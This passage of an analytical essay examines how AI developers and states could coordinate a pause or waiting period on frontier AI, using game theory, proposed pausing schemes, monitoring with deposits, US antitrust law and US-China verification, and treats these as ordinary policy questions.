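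According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Satya Nadella of Microsoft was another rival company head who backed the plan within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. The White House was hostile. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suggested that someone had "orchestrated" an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which set off the debate.

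Two weeks later, Trump published an AI safety accord. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine).

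In November Amodei outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. It would require risk assessments, embedded evaluators and outside testing, and the testers could block a model's release or even its training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders said companies should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems, and that Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also raises the suspicion that the companies may want regulation to block new competitors.

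Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A joint slowdown would tend to preserve the existing order, so a leader's support for one is weak evidence that its rivals would also want one. Altman's support is somewhat better evidence, since Karpf describes OpenAI as losing ground to Anthropic. But both companies would benefit from rules that kept newcomers out.

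### A failed test as the signal

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a scheme that comes close to a correlation device. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. When the other developers are told, they pause work on similar models, restrict access to those already released, and stop publishing related research. They resume once the first developer has investigated the problem and the models meet a safety threshold.

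A failed test is therefore a signal for every developer to pace. Because they all receive the same signal, it can coordinate them without private recommendations if they are in a stag hunt. The failed test is also evidence of danger, which may convince them that they are in a stag hunt.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in how much they add to the signal:

| Version | Who tells the others | Who checks that they pause | Who decides when they resume |
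|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The developer, by publishing its results | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer |
| Agreement | The developer | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests everyone's models | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

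They consider the mutual auditor close to the best compromise between what is desirable and what is feasible. Unlike the other versions, the voluntary version relies entirely on the signal and public pressure.

A company that is behind might want to trigger a pause so it can catch up. The auditor could prevent this by counting a failure only if the model that failed is at least as capable as the best existing models.

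Like a public warning in Ding's model, the signal may also prompt rivals to speed up. An auditor could announce a pause without naming the company whose model had failed. If there were five developers, each of the others would know only that it was one of four rivals, but if there were only two, the other would know which company it was.

Ending the pause is harder than starting it. Alaga and Schuett expect developers whose own models did not fail to want to resume first. Suppose again that racing alone is worth 5 if the technology is dangerous and 9 if it is safe, while mutual pacing is worth 7. After a failed test, a company puts the chance of danger at 80%. Racing alone would then yield 5.8 on average, less than mutual pacing, so the company pauses. If reassuring results lower its estimate to 40%, racing alone yields 7.4, and it wants to resume.

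Alaga and Schuett suggest that the threshold for resuming should perhaps be stricter than the threshold for pausing. This is a sensible precaution, but the auditor would then tell companies to keep waiting when the evidence of danger was weaker than the evidence that made them stop, which is when advice alone is most likely to fail.

Since 2023, companies have mainly adopted the parts of the scheme that each can carry out alone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Parekh reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. But no leading developer has publicly promised to stop when a rival's model fails a test.

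### Sixty days as a focal point

Amodei's proposed wait has some qualities of a focal point, because it is simple and every developer has heard of it. But the proposal gives a range of 60 to 90 days, and companies would fail to coordinate if each expected the others to choose a different number. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which it calls an experiment. A government or a recommender could help just by naming one number.

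The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it does may be due to how far a company would fall behind if it waited alone. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added a waiting period to a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. If the same figures apply to a single company, one that waited while its rivals did not would be set back by the same amounts.

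*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls even a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A leader could therefore probably wait 14 days alone and stay ahead, but it might lose its lead if it waited 60. If so, a company would follow a recommendation to wait 60 days only if it expected its rivals to wait too.

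Companies could also announce the same wait but mean different things by it, because someone has to decide when training has finished, whether the new model is much stronger than the last one, and which research improves capabilities rather than safety. An AI company cannot see which model its rival's researchers are using, whereas petrol stations in Perth could look up their rivals' prices every day.

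The wait would also achieve less than Amodei hopes, even if everyone observed it. He writes in his September essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock find that a 60-day wait falls well short of that, because companies would continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, writes that the inadequacy of the 14-day version left him almost speechless. Still, a modest wait that companies observed could give each of them evidence that the others will follow a recommendation.

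### A scheme for two developers

Suppose companies A and B finish training equally capable models in the same week. A recommender could coordinate a 60-day wait as follows:

1. **Reports.** Evaluators inside each company tell the recommender when training has finished and how the model scored on secret tests. Each company also sends a confidential list of the research it wants to continue.
2. **Recommendation.** If the scores exceed a published threshold, the recommender publicly advises both companies not to use the new models for capability research for 60 days. It also tells each company privately which projects count as safety research and may continue.
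3. **Monitoring.** Every week, the evaluators tell both companies whether the other has kept to the limit. They reveal nothing else about its work.
4. **Breach.** If the evaluators confirm that one company has broken the wait, the recommender advises both that they may race for a week. After that, it advises both to resume waiting.

In the stag hunt, the recommendation needs no penalties. The weekly notices help keep each company at least 5/7 sure that the other will comply.

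In the prisoner's dilemma, monitoring reduces the temptation to cheat but does not remove it. Suppose the payoffs build up evenly over the 60 days. If nobody checked until the end, a company would gain 2 by racing throughout. With weekly checks, it gains only 2 × 7/60, or about 0.23, before its rival finds out. It then loses about 0.82 the following week, when both race, so a company that cheats early ends up worse off.

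In the last week, however, participants have no following week in which to lose anything. Cooperation would therefore fail in that week and then in every earlier one, back to the first day, as in any repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round.

A small penalty would prevent this. If each company leaves a deposit slightly larger than 0.23, which it forfeits by cheating, neither gains by racing in the last week, and the earlier weeks hold too. The less often the evaluators report, the larger the deposit has to be:

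| Time between checks | Smallest deposit that removes the gain from cheating |
|---|---|
| 60 days | 2.00 |
| 30 days | 1.00 |
| 7 days | 0.23 |
| 1 day | 0.03 |

These figures assume that the evaluators catch every breach. If they missed half of the breaches in the last week, the deposit would have to be twice as large.

The evaluators could also accuse a company wrongly. If each weekly notice has a 1% chance of being a false alarm, and each company receives nine of them, about one wait in six will have at least one. The scheme therefore suspends the wait for a week instead of abandoning it.

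Releasing both companies to race for a week needs no enforcement, because each prefers to race if the other does. Releasing only the injured company might seem fairer, but the company that cheated would then get −5 for that week (on a 60-day scale) by holding back and 0 by racing too, so it would disobey.

Some parts of the scheme therefore need more than a signal:

| Step | What it needs besides a signal |
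|---|---|
| Reporting a finished model and its scores | Inspectors, because a company can gain time by reporting late |
| Advising both companies to wait | Nothing in the stag hunt, but a deposit or legal penalty in the prisoner's dilemma |
| Deciding which research may continue | An agreed way to appeal, and inspectors who can check what the research really is |
| Reporting compliance each week | Inspectors who can see which model is doing the work |
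| Letting both companies race after a breach | Nothing |
| Taking a deposit | A court, or a third party that already holds the money |
| Ending the wait | Nothing if the date is fixed, but an adjudicator if it can change |

Embedded evaluators could carry out the inspections but could not impose the penalties. Amodei compares them with the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies in a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up.

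### Antitrust law

US companies that adopted this scheme could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually treat agreements between competitors to limit output like price-fixing and rule them illegal outright. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a coordinated pause has the form of such an agreement, because competitors would promise each other to stop developing and releasing products.

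The antitrust risk depends on how the pause is arranged. Felstead sees little danger in a voluntary pause that each company decides on for itself, without any agreement. A formal pausing contract is the riskiest of the private versions. Separate contracts with a mutual auditor are easier to defend, but a failed test at one company would still restrict another's output. The RealPage cases show that competitors can face lawsuits for relying on the same adviser, even if they are free to ignore its advice.

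This creates a conflict between making a pause effective and keeping it lawful. Felstead notes that commitments, notifications, verification and consequences for cheating are also evidence of an agreement. In the scheme for A and B, a plaintiff's lawyer would probably point first to the deposit and the weekly notices.

A good safety reason might not be a defence under antitrust law. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding by engineers, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", which is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial. Felstead thinks that a court might be more lenient with AI, since the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. But a company that tested this would risk years of litigation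 and triple damages, and a promise of leniency from federal officials would not bind the states.

Antitrust law poses the fewest problems in the stag hunt, where a recommendation can be enough for companies to coordinate. A public body could announce that the latest models warrant a 60-day wait, and each company could independently decide to follow the announcement, without promising anything, because it expected the others to follow it. In the prisoner's dilemma, companies would need binding commitments, which are the most suspect under antitrust law.

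Even public statements can raise antitrust concerns. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused the marketing company Valassis of using a call with stock analysts to invite its main rival to end a price war. Anthropic has said that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. That statement differs from an offer to raise prices, but a cautious lawyer might still prefer that a government act first.

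The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and new guidance could clarify when a safety pause deserves a full weighing of benefits and harms. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution. Companies that stop because the law requires it are not conspiring, so Amodei's proposed waiting period would largely avoid the antitrust problem if Congress enacted it.

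An exemption for private talks is more controversial. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for one a ruse. Felstead also opposes a general exemption and wants conditions that would stop companies from using safety talks as cover for ordinary collusion. A recommender could help meet such conditions if it kept a record that regulators could inspect and never passed on information about prices, customers or release plans. Otherwise, its private exchanges with each company would be an obvious way to hide a cartel.

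### Two states

Antitrust law would not prevent the United States and China from agreeing to slow down, and each could order its own companies to comply. With only two players, each would also know who was responsible for a breach. But almost every other part of the scheme would be harder for states than for AI developers.

The United States may not need China's cooperation for a short wait. Parekh reports Amodei's view that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. In Gould and Bostock's model, a 60-day wait causes a delay of about four months, so the United States could wait that long alone and probably keep its lead. At the same ratio, a 90-day wait would cause a delay of just over six months, which could erase the lead. An extra year or two would almost certainly require China to slow down as well.

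No court could hold the two governments' deposits or make them pay. The main penalty for cheating would be that the other side resumed racing. This can be enough to deter cheating if the agreement has no known last day. Suppose the states are in the prisoner's dilemma and check each other at regular intervals. A state that cheats gains 2 in one interval and loses 7 in the next, when both race. Cheating therefore brings no expected net gain if the chance of another interval is at least 2/7, or about 29%. With weekly checks, this condition is easy to meet. If each check took a year, there would have to be at least a 29% chance that the race was still undecided a year later.

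Frequent checks would require giving foreign evaluators an employee's access to military laboratories, which few governments would allow. A waiting period restricts which model researchers use. Outsiders can estimate how many chips a data centre has and how much electricity it uses, but those figures would be much the same whether or not the researchers complied. States might therefore do better to limit the size of training runs, which is easier to observe from outside, than to adopt the waiting period that suits companies.

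*Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, calls a verified pause an extremely complex form of arms control. Existing arrangements are much more modest. Amodei welcomes steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could give both governments the same evidence of danger at the same time, which is the first thing a joint recommendation needs. But neither government would have to act on a report, and each might suspect the other of exaggerating an incident to slow its rival down.

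Amodei also wants to keep controls on chip exports to China while seeking cooperation on safety. Keeping the controls protects the US lead, but it takes away an obvious reward the United States could offer China for restraint.

Each government would also have good reason to distrust a recommender built by the other. Each could supply its own model, and the recommendation to pace could take effect only if both models agreed. If each model independently recognised a real danger 80% of the time, both would recognise it only 64% of the time. If one warning were enough, the pair would catch 96% of dangers, but either government could trigger a slowdown whenever it liked by rigging its own model. Requiring both to agree prevents this but gives each government a veto, much as in ordinary negotiations.

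### Signals that need no AI

A published threshold is the simplest alternative. For example, any developer whose model exceeds a certain test score might have to wait 60 days. Everyone can read the rule in advance, and nobody has to trust a recommender's judgment. But developers can train models to score just below the threshold, as Alaga and Schuett warn, and a fixed number may soon be out of date. An AI system could suggest revisions as technology changed, but if the threshold changed too often, companies would no longer know what to expect of each other.

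A treaty body could settle disputes and would have more authority than an AI system. Felstead quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", and governments would probably want people to adjudicate. But a committee that took three months to decide whether a project counted as safety research would answer after a 60-day wait had ended. An AI system could issue a provisional ruling the same day, which would stand unless the committee reversed it.

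A joint evaluation institute would test the models itself, so it would not have to rely on what rivals claimed. It could announce "wait" or "continue" without an AI recommender. If the institute had staff from both countries, each government would have people inside who could say whether the tests were fair.

AI would probably be most useful to such an institute as an inspector. To verify a wait, someone has to examine huge numbers of computer records and work out which model did which research. AI can already do some comparable work. Parekh reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and that its models found many of them. Inspecting a company that was trying to hide a breach of the wait would be harder, since the company could alter the records before the AI read them.

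The AI system could also search confidential submissions for acceptable terms, faster than a committee could and in a way a threshold cannot. But it need not issue the recommendations, since a simple program can deal the cards even in Chicken. The institute could publish the rule and issue the recommendations itself, and use AI to propose terms and check records. If one side stopped trusting the AI system, the institute could then replace it without renegotiating the wait.
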